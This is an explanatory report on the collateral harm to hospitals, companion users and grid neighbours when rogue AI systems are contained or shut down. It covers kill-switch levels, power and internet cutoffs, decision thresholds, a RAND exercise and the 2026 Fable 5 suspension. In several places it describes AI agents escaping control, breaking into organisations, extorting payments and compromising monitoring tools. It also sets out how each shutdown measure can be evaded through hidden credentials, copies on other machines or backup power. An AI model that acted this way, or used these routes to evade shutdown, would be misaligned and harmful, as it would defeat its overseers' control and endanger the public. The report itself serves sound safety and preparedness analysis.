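# Collateral Harm to Dependent People When Rogue AI Systems Are Contained or Shut Down

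## What does containing a rogue AI involve, and who depends on what is cut off?

Containing a rogue AI system means limiting what it can reach or do after its operators have lost control of it. Measures range from suspending one customer's account to cutting a data center's electricity, and many also interrupt services that other people rely on. Hospitals, companies and individuals often use the same commercial models on the same rented machines, so an order aimed at one rogue system can affect people who have never heard of it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) observes that research on loss of control has dealt almost entirely with preventing it. The side effects of a response have received even less attention than the response itself.

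In a hypothetical case, a group of twelve hospitals rents a general-purpose AI model from a developer, which runs it on its own servers and answers requests over the internet. In the emergency departments, the model reads nurses' notes and suggests who should see a doctor first (triage). In the pharmacies, it checks each new prescription against the patient's other drugs. At nine one evening, the developer discovers that copies of the same model, working as agents for a different customer, have been opening accounts and entering other companies' computers without anyone's instruction. The developer cannot yet tell whether the fault lies in that customer's setup or in the model, and decides to stop the model everywhere at midnight.

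The agents are a rogue AI system, meaning one that acts outside its operators' control, whether because of its own goals, a malfunction or an interaction between systems. Containment is anything the developer does to limit what they can reach or do. Shutdown is the form of containment that stops a system from running at all, and a kill switch is a technical means, prepared in advance, of stopping it quickly, sometimes on a government's order. Collateral harm is harm that the response, rather than the rogue system, does to people who are not the response's target. An example would be the harm to a patient if a tired pharmacist, checking by hand at night, missed a dangerous drug combination that the model would have caught. The damage at the companies the agents broke into is not collateral harm, because the agents caused it. The shutdown endangers the hospitals' patients but may also protect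 them, because the model might have started to misbehave there too if it had stayed on.

### When an AI is out of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment of the risks of general-purpose AI, sets two conditions for loss of control. One or more general-purpose systems must operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible". The hospital case meets the first condition but appears to fail the second, since the developer can stop the model with a few commands. However, the definition does not specify whether "costly" includes harm to dependent people (those who would be hurt by losing a service, whether or not they know they rely on it). If it does, a system could meet the second condition merely by being indispensable.

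Other definitions require less. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study for the research organization RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) require only that human oversight fail to constrain an autonomous system adequately, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found little agreement in the literature, so they proposed three degrees based on how severe an event is and how hard it is to interrupt. "Deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and containing it is difficult and may require major sacrifices. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and ends in human extinction. Collateral harm is a concern in the first two degrees, where acting can still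 help and responders can choose how to act. Events in this range have already happened, as in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped their intended controls and compromised the AI platform Hugging Face.

The cause of a loss of control matters as well as its degree. In Gruetzemacher's terms, a case is adversarial when an advanced system intentionally works to undermine human control, and accidental when people lose control because of how the situation is structured. For example, several AI systems may interact faster than people can supervise them, or their competition for electricity or money may escalate without anyone intending it. Gruetzemacher also counts as accidental the case in which people have relied on AI for so long that they lose the skills to do without it, or cannot collectively bring themselves to switch it off. This resembles what the *International AI Safety Report* treats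 as "passive" loss of control, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise includes both the passive ceding of control and its active undermining. Dependence on AI is therefore a possible cause of losing control, as well as the reason that regaining it would harm people.

Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers for accidental cases. These automatically interrupt the interaction and then reset quickly, like trading halts on a stock exchange. Adversarial cases call for deliberate escalation, because the opponent adapts. To someone who depends on the service, a circuit breaker may look like a brief fault, while escalation has no obvious end.

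### Where responders can intervene

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes a series of "intervention levels" because AI has no single off switch. The levels run from the hardware and buildings up to the software and communications through which an AI acts. Each has one or more "intervention owners", the parties with technical control over the switch at that level, and these need not include the company that made the AI. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University, names the responsible parties for a similar ladder of measures. The owners in the table below come from that paper, except those for applications and chips, which are based on how companies ordinarily rent computing. The last column is inferred from who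 shares each resource.

| Level | What responders stop | Who controls it | Who else loses service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | One customer's access and credentials | Developer, cloud provider | That customer's own users and clients |
| Model | Every copy that the developer runs | Developer | All customers of the model |
| Application | The software that links a model to tools and data | The company that runs the application | Everyone who uses that application |
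| Chip | One processor, or a group of them | Cloud provider or data center operator | Anyone whose work shares those chips |
| Data center | A whole facility | Data center operator | All tenants of the building |
| Network | Traffic to one address, or to many | Carriers, internet exchanges, operators of shared data centers | Everyone behind the blocked addresses |
| Power | The electricity supply to a site | Utility, grid operator, government | All tenants, and possibly neighbors on the grid |

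Operators can target containment more narrowly within some of these levels. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells a product that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, one agent or a company's entire account. Feldgoise and colleagues make the same point about the lower levels, where a network measure can block one internet address or sever the connections among many, and an infrastructure measure can disconnect one chip or the whole data center. The level alone is therefore a poor guide to the damage. Withdrawing a model may interrupt thousands of customers, while the seemingly more drastic step of unplugging a chip may interrupt only one job.

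How broadly a stop affects people depends on how many of them use the resource it takes away, because responders can rarely cut off a shared resource for the rogue system alone. In the hospital case, suspending the other customer's account would not affect the twelve hospitals. Withdrawing the model would take away their triage and drug checks. Closing the data center might also take away the hospitals' patient records, if they are kept in the same building, and an unrelated firm's payroll. Feldgoise and colleagues write that the broader the impact of an intervention, the more collateral damage or disruption it may cause.

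Responders will still sometimes need the broad measure. Feldgoise and colleagues think that blocking an address or restricting access may be enough when a malicious person misuses a commercial model, but they expect a combination of broader measures for an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge. A narrow measure fails if the system has access that nobody has listed, or if copies run elsewhere. Ownership can also force responders to act more broadly. Colgan and colleagues imagine a mid-sized firm that licenses a model, adapts it for cyber operations and runs it in a colocation data center, where many companies rent space for their machines. The model's developer has no operational control over the adapted agent or its hardware. If the firm does not act, the next party able to act is the data center's operator.

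They make cutting the power the last step because they judge it the least precise and most costly measure. It could also disrupt the neighbors without stopping the target. They report two recent events in which on-site backup power kept data centers running after the grid connection was lost.

An accident in Virginia gives some idea of that disturbance. At 7:56 a.m. on July 22, 2026, a fault struck a high-voltage line, and data centers that together drew about 3,800 megawatts switched to their backup supply. Wharton (2026), in *Dominion Load Transfer Event*, calls it the largest transfer of its kind that PJM, the grid operator for 67 million people between Washington and Chicago, has experienced. According to PJM, the sudden loss of demand caused spikes in voltage and frequency. Customers in northern Virginia noticed flickering lights and noises from their air conditioners and refrigerators,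 Air Freight News reported, and the grid took about ten minutes to stabilize fully. Margins differ between grids. The Texas grid operator has estimated that a sudden loss of more than about 2,600 megawatts would put its system at risk of failure, according to the Wall Street Journal article *A New Threat to Power Grids* (2026). The danger lies in disconnecting many large sites at once, since one building would rarely draw anything near these amounts and an operator carrying out an order could reduce the load in steps.

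### Who depends on what

Feldgoise and colleagues recommend that, before ordering a shutdown, decision-makers establish where the incident originates, which measure or combination of measures would stop it with the least disruption, who owns that measure, and how to verify that it worked. Finding the least disruptive measure requires knowing whom each one would disrupt. Dependent people fall into four classes, which differ mainly in how visible they are to the person giving the order.

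Direct users are the easiest to find, because they have accounts. They include the pharmacist and a person who asks a chatbot about a rash. Other people depend on the AI indirectly, through an organization that uses it to serve them. The patient in the emergency department has no account, may never have consented to anything involving AI, and is not on any list the developer holds. The developer knows the hospital group as one customer, whose traffic may look much like an advertising agency's.

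Another group of people do not use the AI even indirectly but share its cloud provider, network or power supply, like the Virginia households with the flickering lights. A narrow containment measure does not affect them, but under a broad one they can outnumber everyone else affected. Hardly any of them could know in advance that they are exposed.

Direct users also include people attached to an AI companion, a chatbot that serves as a friend, partner or confidant. A hospital that loses a triage model needs a replacement, but someone who has confided in a particular companion for two years may not accept a different one as the same thing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people are forming increasingly strong emotional attachments to AI systems, and that some may try to remove restrictions on these systems for ethical reasons. Some of the people a shutdown would hurt might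 therefore also resist it.

The best figures on current reliance come from hospitals. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 81% of US hospitals used AI in 2025, based on a survey of 2,203 of them. It also found that generative AI, which writes and summarizes, has become more common than predictive AI, which calculates risk scores from patient data. The rogue systems that worry researchers are general-purpose ones, so withdrawing a model would mostly affect the generative tools. A hospital's risk scores come from separate software and would usually remain available, unless responders shut down a cloud or network that the two share.

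*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI within their electronic records in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. About nine in ten of these hospitals used it to predict risks or the course of illness in inpatients, and a little under half used it to recommend treatments. Because 80% of them got at least some of their predictive AI from the company that sells them their records system, a shutdown that reached one large records vendor could affect many hospitals at once. Those hospitals would more likely be urban or part of a larger system. Among hospitals in larger systems, 86% used predictive AI, compared with 37% of independent ones, and 81% of urban hospitals used it, compared with 56% of rural ones. A small rural hospital has less AI to lose, but it can still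 lose its internet connection or its power.

Staff use has grown faster than these institutional figures suggest. More than 80% of the 1,692 doctors who answered the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) used AI professionally, double the share in 2023. Daily use among nurses has doubled to 32%, mainly for patient education, communication and administration, according to *Nurses' daily AI use doubles* (Twenter, 2026). But use is a loose measure of dependence. The physicians used AI mostly for documentation and summarizing, and a doctor who loses a note-writing tool has to spend part of an evening writing notes. The exposure grows as the tools play a larger part in clinical decisions. By November, *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) was reporting that many physicians used AI to review the medical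 literature and make clinical decisions.

Comparable counts for electricity and water companies are hard to find. Somani and colleagues describe AI as increasingly embedded in essential infrastructure, but this doesn't show how many utilities use it. The hospital figures cannot be applied to utilities because adoption varies too much between industries. The *International AI Safety Report* cites US usage rates from 18% in the information sector down to 1.4% in construction and agriculture. Any estimate of how many people depend on AI through their utilities is currently a guess.

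### What decides how much the loss hurts

Shutting down an AI system can be a nuisance in one ward and a disaster in another, and the most obvious reason is how long the shutdown lasts. A hospital can get through a night without automated drug checks by calling in another pharmacist, but after three weeks it has no one left to call. An ordinary outage ends when engineers repair the fault. Gruetzemacher argues that in containment, responders must eliminate the threat before they relax restrictions, since otherwise they return to where they started. In an adversarial case, hospitals would be waiting on an investigation, and no one could reliably tell them when service would resume.

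With three hours' warning, the hospital group can print medication lists, bring in staff and send ambulances elsewhere. Emergency procedures leave less time. Axios reports that under OpenAI's revised system, responders who receive an alert about a dangerous agent must pause its activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes, and that the company aims to make shutdown fully autonomous in severe cases. If a service stopped on this timetable, a hospital that depended on it would have at most half an hour to prepare, and only if someone warned it.

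Even a long, sudden outage can be bearable if there is a substitute ready that staff can use, such as an older model, another supplier or a paper protocol. The usual fallback is manual work, but staff lose that skill without practice. In the AMA's survey, 88% of physicians were at least mildly concerned about losing skills to AI, and the concern was more pronounced among those with under ten years in practice. The survey did not measure whether skills had actually declined. But these newer doctors have the least experience of working unaided, so a hospital would most need to reassure them during a shutdown.

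The harm also depends on how vulnerable the person is. If triage slows by an hour, a healthy adult with a sprained wrist waits longer, but an elderly patient with early sepsis may die. Neither patient has any say in how long the outage lasts or how much notice is given, and neither can arrange a substitute. The developer cannot tell from its list of accounts that either of them depends on the system.

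## How much harm would each way of stopping an AI do?

Nobody has measured the collateral harm of a large AI shutdown, so existing estimates are reasoned guesses about what people would lose under each method. They suggest that harm is fairly small when responders act on one account or building, but much greater when they interfere with networks or electricity that a whole region shares. Gruetzemacher sorts containment into three classes on a similar basis.

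Class 0 includes everything up to the disruption of a single data center. In Class 1, responders shut down groups of machines or whole cloud regions, disrupt networks, or disable autonomous robots. Class 2 is a widespread emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure, such as electricity and industrial production. Gruetzemacher expects Class 2 to affect billions of people by disrupting medical care, food and water, and would reserve it for when humanity is about to lose its power to decide anything.

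Gruetzemacher admits that the boundaries between the classes are vague, but the gap between Class 0 and Class 1 may be wide. A system that has spread beyond one data center has probably spread to many, so closing just two or three would rarely be the right response. If closing one data center fails, the next measure worth trying could affect a whole region.

### From one account to one region

Colgan and colleagues list a way each step of their ladder can fail. The table below shows these failures alongside a rough speed for each step, inferred from who has to act.

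| Measure | How fast it could work | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Revoking an account or credentials | Minutes after someone decides | The system holds credentials that no human knows about |
| Stopping the model | Minutes on the developer's own servers | Copies already run on machines the developer does not control |
| Closing a data center | Quickly if the operator agrees, much later if a court must order it | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
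| Compelling networks to disconnect a site | As fast as the slowest of many companies | One missed connection leaves a way out |
| Cutting power from the grid | No quick legal route in the United States | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system uses computers abroad |

A measure that fails to stop an AI still does its collateral harm. In the case of the twelve hospitals, trying first to revoke the other customer's credentials loses only time if it fails. Stopping the model is riskier, because if copies of the agents are running on someone else's machines, the shutdown harms patients without ending the break-ins.

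In an adversarial case these losses would also add up, because responders would keep each step in force until the threat was gone. When the developer moved on to closing a data center, the hospitals would still be without the triage model and might lose their patient records as well. Later they might also lose their internet connection.

Class 1 measures can hurt people whose own computers never stop. Gruetzemacher warns that if digital infrastructure fails for days, across a region or more widely, it could cause severe supply shocks or a complete breakdown of supply chains. A hospital whose computers all work could then run short of drugs because its distributor cannot process orders. These measures also work only if the rogue system relies on infrastructure the authorities can reach, which Gruetzemacher thinks responders must check. If the system has spread to consumer devices, closing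 a cloud region would hurt the customers who use it and leave much of the rogue system running.

### Cutting the electricity

Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could quickly and lawfully cut the power to an AI system as a last resort. Their argument concerns cases between a minor incident and a civilizational emergency, in which a moderately capable system runs on identifiable hardware and no developer can switch it off. In a minor incident, the developer would simply stop the software. In a civilizational emergency, officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles.

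Their example is the adapted cyber agent that the mid-sized firm is supposed to control in the shared data center. Over several weeks, the agent gains unauthorized access to a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospital systems, and starts extracting payments from them. The response would also harm any of these hospitals that keep their records in the same building.

Responders would cut the power only after milder steps had failed, which Colgan and colleagues think could happen in four ways. The developer may be unwilling to act, for commercial or legal reasons, or may be unable to. The rogue system may have compromised the tools that responders would use to watch and stop it. Or people may not agree in time that the system is out of control. An order to cut the power could also fail for five reasons, including the difficulty of locating the system, on-site backup power,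 and several legal and institutional uncertainties.

A rogue AI is harder to find than the size of AI data centers suggests. Running a model takes far less computing than training it, so the sites that could host a rogue system are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could have trained it. Shutting down the wrong building would cut off service to its tenants without containing the AI.

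The evidence on backup power comes from accidents like the one in Virginia in July 2026. *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Savalia, 2026) describes how data centers can drop off the grid within seconds. NERC, which oversees grid reliability in North America, had already investigated a similar event in 2024. PJM is now considering "ride-through" standards, according to *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements after 3.8 GW of load* (Howland, 2026). Such standards generally require equipment to stay connected during a brief disturbance. No one was trying to stop an AI in these events, but they suggest that opening a switch at the substation would be unlikely to stop the machines inside a data center.

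Cutting a site's grid connection leaves its batteries and generators running, so somebody would have to disable those too to shut the site down. An operator willing to do that could instead switch off only the rogue system's machines and leave the other tenants running. Cutting the grid connection is therefore most useful when the operator refuses or cannot be reached, but then nobody inside can separate the rogue system from a hospital's records. Backup power gives the other tenants some time to move their work, but it gives the rogue system the same time.

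Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that the legal obstacle is mostly a lack of any provision in grid laws and rules for urgently disconnecting an industrial site because of what its computers are doing to people thousands of miles away. The authorities might eventually get a court order, but by then the system could have copied itself elsewhere. Existing powers are meant to protect the electricity supply. For example, Combs (2026) reports in *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* that a US emergency order of October 2026 allows a power distributor to direct large customers to their backup supply to prevent blackouts. A data center that complied would reduce demand on the grid, but its computers would keep running on backup power.

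Colgan and colleagues treat this slowness as a defect because it delays stopping the agent. It is also a safeguard for dependent people, since a court hearing may be the only point at which a hospital in the same building could object or ask for time. A faster procedure would need another way to hear from them. Current policy proposals do not offer a workable procedure, fast or slow, because they concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out the decision.

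The analysis covers only US authority and systems that cannot quickly re-establish themselves elsewhere. Some agents appear able to move to almost any device. Colgan and colleagues think cutting the power is unlikely to stop those agents, and if it failed, the tenants would have lost their service without any benefit.

### Measures with worldwide reach

Vermeer (2025), in the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, assumes that local measures no longer suffice against a rogue AI that has spread around the world, or soon will. The AI is also assumed to pose an imminent and catastrophic threat to human well-being and to the continuity of the US government. Vermeer examines three options the United States might conceivably carry out alone and at short notice: shutting down the global internet, damaging electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, and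 releasing specialized AI tools against the rogue AI.

The internet has no central switch, and Vermeer considers three ways of approximating one. In the first, the largest carriers would all stop announcing the routes by which data reach their networks, which would make nearly the entire internet unreachable. This might happen fast, but the US government would need control of almost all of these carriers at once, and most of them are probably based abroad. Monitoring systems would probably also detect the change and start reversing it.

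Alternatively, the government could shut down the root servers of the domain name system, the directory that turns a website's name into the numerical address that computers use. Vermeer thinks this may be more feasible, because nine of the twelve organizations that run the root servers are based in the United States and the other three are in allied countries. Many networks keep their own copies of the directory, so most lookups would fail only after about a day. After that, people could no longer reach most online services by name, but a capable AI might keep using the numerical addresses.

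The third way is to disable the internet's physical infrastructure. The world has more than 1,000 active exchange points, where networks pass traffic to one another, and more than 600 undersea cables in operation or planned. Vermeer estimates that disabling the top 10 to 20 exchange points and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt a large majority of internet traffic. He considers a full disconnection infeasible on any useful timescale. It would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and private links and satellites would still carry some data.

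Shutting down the internet would cut off service to almost everyone. Vermeer lists industrial control systems, finance, public safety, traffic control and military functions among those that now depend on it, and he expects massive economic harm and significant harm to human well-being if a shutdown came without preparation. At best, the shutdown would contain the rogue system. People would still have to eradicate it and coordinate that work without the internet.

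An electromagnetic pulse would do more damage and be less certain to affect its target. Nuclear warheads detonated high above the Earth would induce damaging voltages in electronics on the ground. At the benchmark peak strength of 50,000 volts per meter, an antenna one centimeter long would pick up 500 volts, which could permanently damage small components connected to it. But the field weakens quickly away from the center. A single detonation would reach three quarters of peak strength over only about 100,000 square kilometers, so it would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations to cover the contiguous United States at that strength, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land.

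Vermeer sets out four assumptions that would all have to hold. The pulse must actually disable the electronics, enough suitable weapons must be available, the attack must hurt the AI more than it hurts humanity's ability to fight it, and other nuclear powers must not mistake it for a first strike and retaliate. The first is uncertain because a metal-clad building without windows reduces the field inside it tenfold, and large computing facilities may have comparable shielding. The power grid is badly exposed because long wires collect more of the energy than short ones do. The attack could therefore leave a rogue system's processors intact and still cut off electricity to the surrounding homes and hospitals. Losing the grid might eventually shut down the AI as well, but a data center with generators would last much longer without it than a patient on a ventilator.

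Shutting down the domain name system would also tend to affect people more than an AI. Vermeer describes the system as a solution to a human problem, which an AI may not share. An extreme measure may therefore harm dependent people more than its target. Responders who move to a harsher measure because they assume it will be more effective could be wrong about its effectiveness, even when they are right about the harm.

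Vermeer considers AI tools the least destructive of his options, less damaging to human infrastructure than a pulse or an internet shutdown. They are also the most speculative. One kind, "digital vermin", would copy itself across computers and use up the processing capacity that the rogue system needs. It would presumably also slow down any hospital computers it spread to. The other kind, a hunter/killer AI, would find the rogue system and delete it, but if it had enough freedom to succeed, it might itself escape human control. Vermeer would ideally give these tools a kill switch, but he regards it as optional because the rogue system might find and use it. Gruetzemacher would rather use the tools after containment, to remove what is left of the rogue system, because they do not immediately cut it off from its computers, networks or power.

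Vermeer gives numbers for detonations, servers and cables but does not estimate casualties, describing the harm to people only as massive or severe. The closest evidence for estimating that harm is deaths in past blackouts. Vermeer concludes that existing tools may be ineffective against a rogue system that has spread worldwide, and that governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis so that they can combine local and national measures and avoid a drastic global one.

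### When should a measure trigger?

People have to decide when the danger justifies the harm. With Gruetzemacher's circuit breakers, they decide in advance by setting the limit that triggers the device, and governments and companies could install these now with fairly little political difficulty. With deliberate escalation, people at progressively higher levels of authority decide on each step, which Gruetzemacher thinks requires the kind of authorization that governments use for national security.

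Gruetzemacher suggests that systems restart in a "safe mode" for diagnosis until someone has verified that the threat is gone, so even a quick reset may not immediately restore normal service for dependent people. A circuit breaker also trips regardless of who is connected, and Gruetzemacher wants it to disconnect by default if the breaker itself is compromised. That default is sensible for a trading program, but in an emergency department a sudden disconnection may be more dangerous than staying connected.

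Gruetzemacher proposes that responders use each class of containment once an incident's harm reaches the same order of magnitude as the damage the containment might do. If closing a cloud region would cause a billion dollars of harm, responders should close it when the incident reaches roughly that scale. The rule is easy to understand, and it stops a small incident from triggering a vast response. It also requires someone to estimate the collateral harm beforehand, which hardly anyone does now.

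But the rule compares the two harms as if both were certain. The harm from the measure is close to certain, because the service will stop whether or not the alarm is true. The harm from the rogue system is certain only if there is a rogue system, and the measure prevents that harm only if it works. Let C be the collateral harm, D the further damage the rogue system would do if nobody acted, p the probability that the alarm is true, and s the share of the damage that the measure would prevent. On average, acting does less harm than waiting only if

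p × s × D > C.

Gruetzemacher's rule is the special case in which p and s both equal 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that withdrawing the hospital model everywhere would cause four deaths and leaving the agents alone would cause six. Under Gruetzemacher's rule, the model should be withdrawn. But if the alarm has a 30% chance of being true and withdrawal would prevent 80% of the damage, withdrawal would save an expected 0.3 × 0.8 × 6, or about 1.4 lives, while causing four deaths. The agents would have to threaten about 17 lives for withdrawal to break even.

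Even with a good detector, p can be low because real incidents are rare. For example, a monitor might catch 99% of real losses of control and give a false alarm on one day in a thousand. If real incidents occur on one day in ten thousand, false alarms will outnumber true ones by about ten to one, so each alarm has a 9% chance of being true. If this monitor triggered a circuit breaker directly, most of the resulting interruptions to hospitals would be unnecessary. That may be tolerable if each interruption lasts a minute, but not if the breaker controls a regional network.

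Gruetzemacher cites false alarms as his reason for generally keeping automatic triggers away from Class 2, and he requires "extremely high-confidence verification" before anyone uses Class 2 measures. His framework therefore includes the probability as a separate condition at the top of the scale, but the rule that sets the thresholds omits it, and his paper does not cover detecting and verifying an incident. This leaves Class 1 the least protected, because its measures could cut off whole cloud regions and the paper sets no comparable standard of proof for them.

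Even with p included, the formula can favor acting on low odds. If D is the death of all eight billion people and C is ten million deaths, it favors acting whenever p × s exceeds about one in 800. Few people would want an official to cause ten million deaths on those odds, and separately requiring high confidence is one way to prevent that. But Gruetzemacher concedes that high confidence may be impossible to reach quickly. He also suggests that protocols may be needed for defaulting to Class 2 when nobody can reach the people in charge of the infrastructure, which would remove the human check when information is worst.

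Gruetzemacher sets the threshold at a certain level of societal damage, which could mean damage already done. Only future damage should count, because shutting off a cloud region cannot undo a past break-in. C also grows with the length of the shutdown, which the decision-maker will seldom know. Preparation that lowers C would lower the threshold too, and Gruetzemacher hopes it would make leaders more willing to act.

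### What officials chose in an exercise

Exercises at RAND give some idea of how people decide when they do not know whether they face a rogue AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four two-hour runs of a scenario called "Robot Insurgency", held over two months from spring 2025. Participants played senior US national security officials and had to recommend a response to the president.

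In the first turn, a huge cyberattack has struck vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power control systems. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, have spread through digital systems worldwide and are taking over factories. Their motive is unknown.

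The players' response depended heavily on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to respond assertively, including by moving to preempt China around Taiwan. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks before the agents spread further. They saw these responses as mutually exclusive. Whom they blamed therefore affected both the kind and the size of the harm they risked, from war with a state to the interruption of networks their own public used. If they guessed wrong, they could cause one of these harms without reducing the danger they meant to address.

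The players said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would push them toward more aggressive responses and toward preventive action, even if that action was disruptive. Following the formula would lead to a different response to a doubtful alarm, but the players' reaction is understandable when 26 people have already died and the next attack might be larger.

The players in all four runs sought to shut down potentially infected systems and isolate critical infrastructure from attack, but doubted that the government could do so. They asked which systems were riskiest, whether it was possible to stop only those, and which infrastructure to disconnect first. Lacking a better guide, they used the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. They expected their emergency measures to affect society significantly but did not know how, and asked for more detail.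 After a rogue AI was confirmed in the second turn, their ideas for attacking it ranged from isolating one infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They also wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care.

The players favored some responses whatever the cause of the attack, and called them "no-regret" responses. Strengthening the cyberdefenses of critical infrastructure fits that description well. Isolating data centers that might be compromised was also on the list, but it fits only from the point of view of the person giving the order. It could cut a hospital off from its records, which would be especially regrettable if the suspicion proved wrong.

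An exercise like this can reveal what decision-makers would ask for and find missing. All four groups wanted a targeted shutdown and doubted that the government could carry one out, which is useful evidence about preparedness because the groups had different members. The exercise cannot show how likely such an attack is, whether a given measure would work, or how many people the measure would hurt. Smith and colleagues say that judging the best policies would take a large enough number of runs, and they changed the scenario slightly between these four. Of the 50 players, 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, and 17 were current or former government officials. The officials serving at the time came from the departments of defense, state, treasury and commerce and from the intelligence agencies. That list does not include health or emergency management, whose staff would have known most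 about dependent people.

The design also kept players from seeing the results of their choices, because RAND had written both turns in advance. A group that recommended a sweeping shutdown in the first turn would not have seen hospitals struggling as a result in the second.

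## What happened to users when AI systems were stopped?

The RAND players never learned how their shutdowns affected the public, but several real stoppages provide some evidence of what users lose. The best documented began on June 12, 2026, when a US government order led the AI company Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models worldwide for 19 days. Neither model was rogue; officials feared that people would misuse them. The episode can therefore indicate how withdrawing a model affects its users, but not whether withdrawal would stop an escaped AI.

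### An order about foreigners that cut off everyone

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 three days earlier. The two share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to partners in Project Glasswing, its program for finding flaws in important software before attackers do.

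The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday. The company had to suspend all access by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The law firm HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models kept running.

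The order restricted access by nationality, an odd way to separate dangerous users from safe ones. In *The Anthropic episode*, the law professor Christakis attributes this to the government's use of export controls. These were probably the strongest power it could use immediately, and they cover access by foreigners but not an American's use of an American model at home. He thinks officials were content for everyone to lose the models, since they had reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw them voluntarily. As written, the order cut off a French or British team defending critical infrastructure but not a cybercriminal with a US passport. In practice they all lost access, because the company carrying out the order did not separate users by nationality.

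The government and Anthropic still disagree about the danger. Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards that led it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports former White House AI czar David Sacks's account of the government's position, which was that the technique made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or pull the model. Anthropic tested weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities.

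If Anthropic is right, the suspension prevented very little, because the share of the damage prevented (s in the earlier formula) is close to zero when an attacker can switch to another model. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) gives the best argument for acting anyway. A government cannot take a capability back once it has spread, so waiting for proof that a model is uniquely dangerous may mean acting too late. That argument applies better to a model whose weights people could copy than to this one, which Anthropic could switch off at any time and did switch off within hours.

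On June 26, the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". There were more than 100 of these companies and institutions, according to Fatimah (2026) in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, describe them as cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The exemption also covered the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). So officials restored service first to organizations that protect other people, but only to American ones.

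The department lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day with a newly trained filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledges that the filter also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. DW reports that the department reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances change or Anthropic fails to meet its commitments.

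### Who was harmed, and what they used instead

Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. That is how many people could use it, and hardly any of them can have come to depend on it in three days.

The only careful measurement of the effect concerns programmers. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) treated the suspension as a natural experiment. It followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 on the code-sharing site GitHub and compared them with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. Hua counted how many of their pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, were accepted ("merged") within seven days.

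The developers switched models almost immediately. While Fable 5 was available, 82.3% of their pull requests named it as the model used. During the suspension, 0.9% named it and 74.6% named Opus 4.8, which scores about 11 points lower on a standard coding benchmark. Their work continued much as before. Access to Fable 5 raised the merge rate by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3), so the true effect could be zero. The developers opened 5.0 pull requests a day during the suspension, compared with 4.8 before Fable 5's release.

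This is good evidence that the suspension did not stop these people from working, but weaker evidence that they lost nothing. In a sample of the pull requests, 95% had been merged by the person who wrote them, usually without anyone else's approval, so somewhat worse code could have passed unnoticed. More than nine in ten of the group's pull requests were already being merged before Fable 5 existed, so a better model had little room to raise that rate. When the model returned, only 26.9% of the group's pull requests named it. Users may not have missed it much, but Anthropic had also capped how much of their subscription they could use on it.

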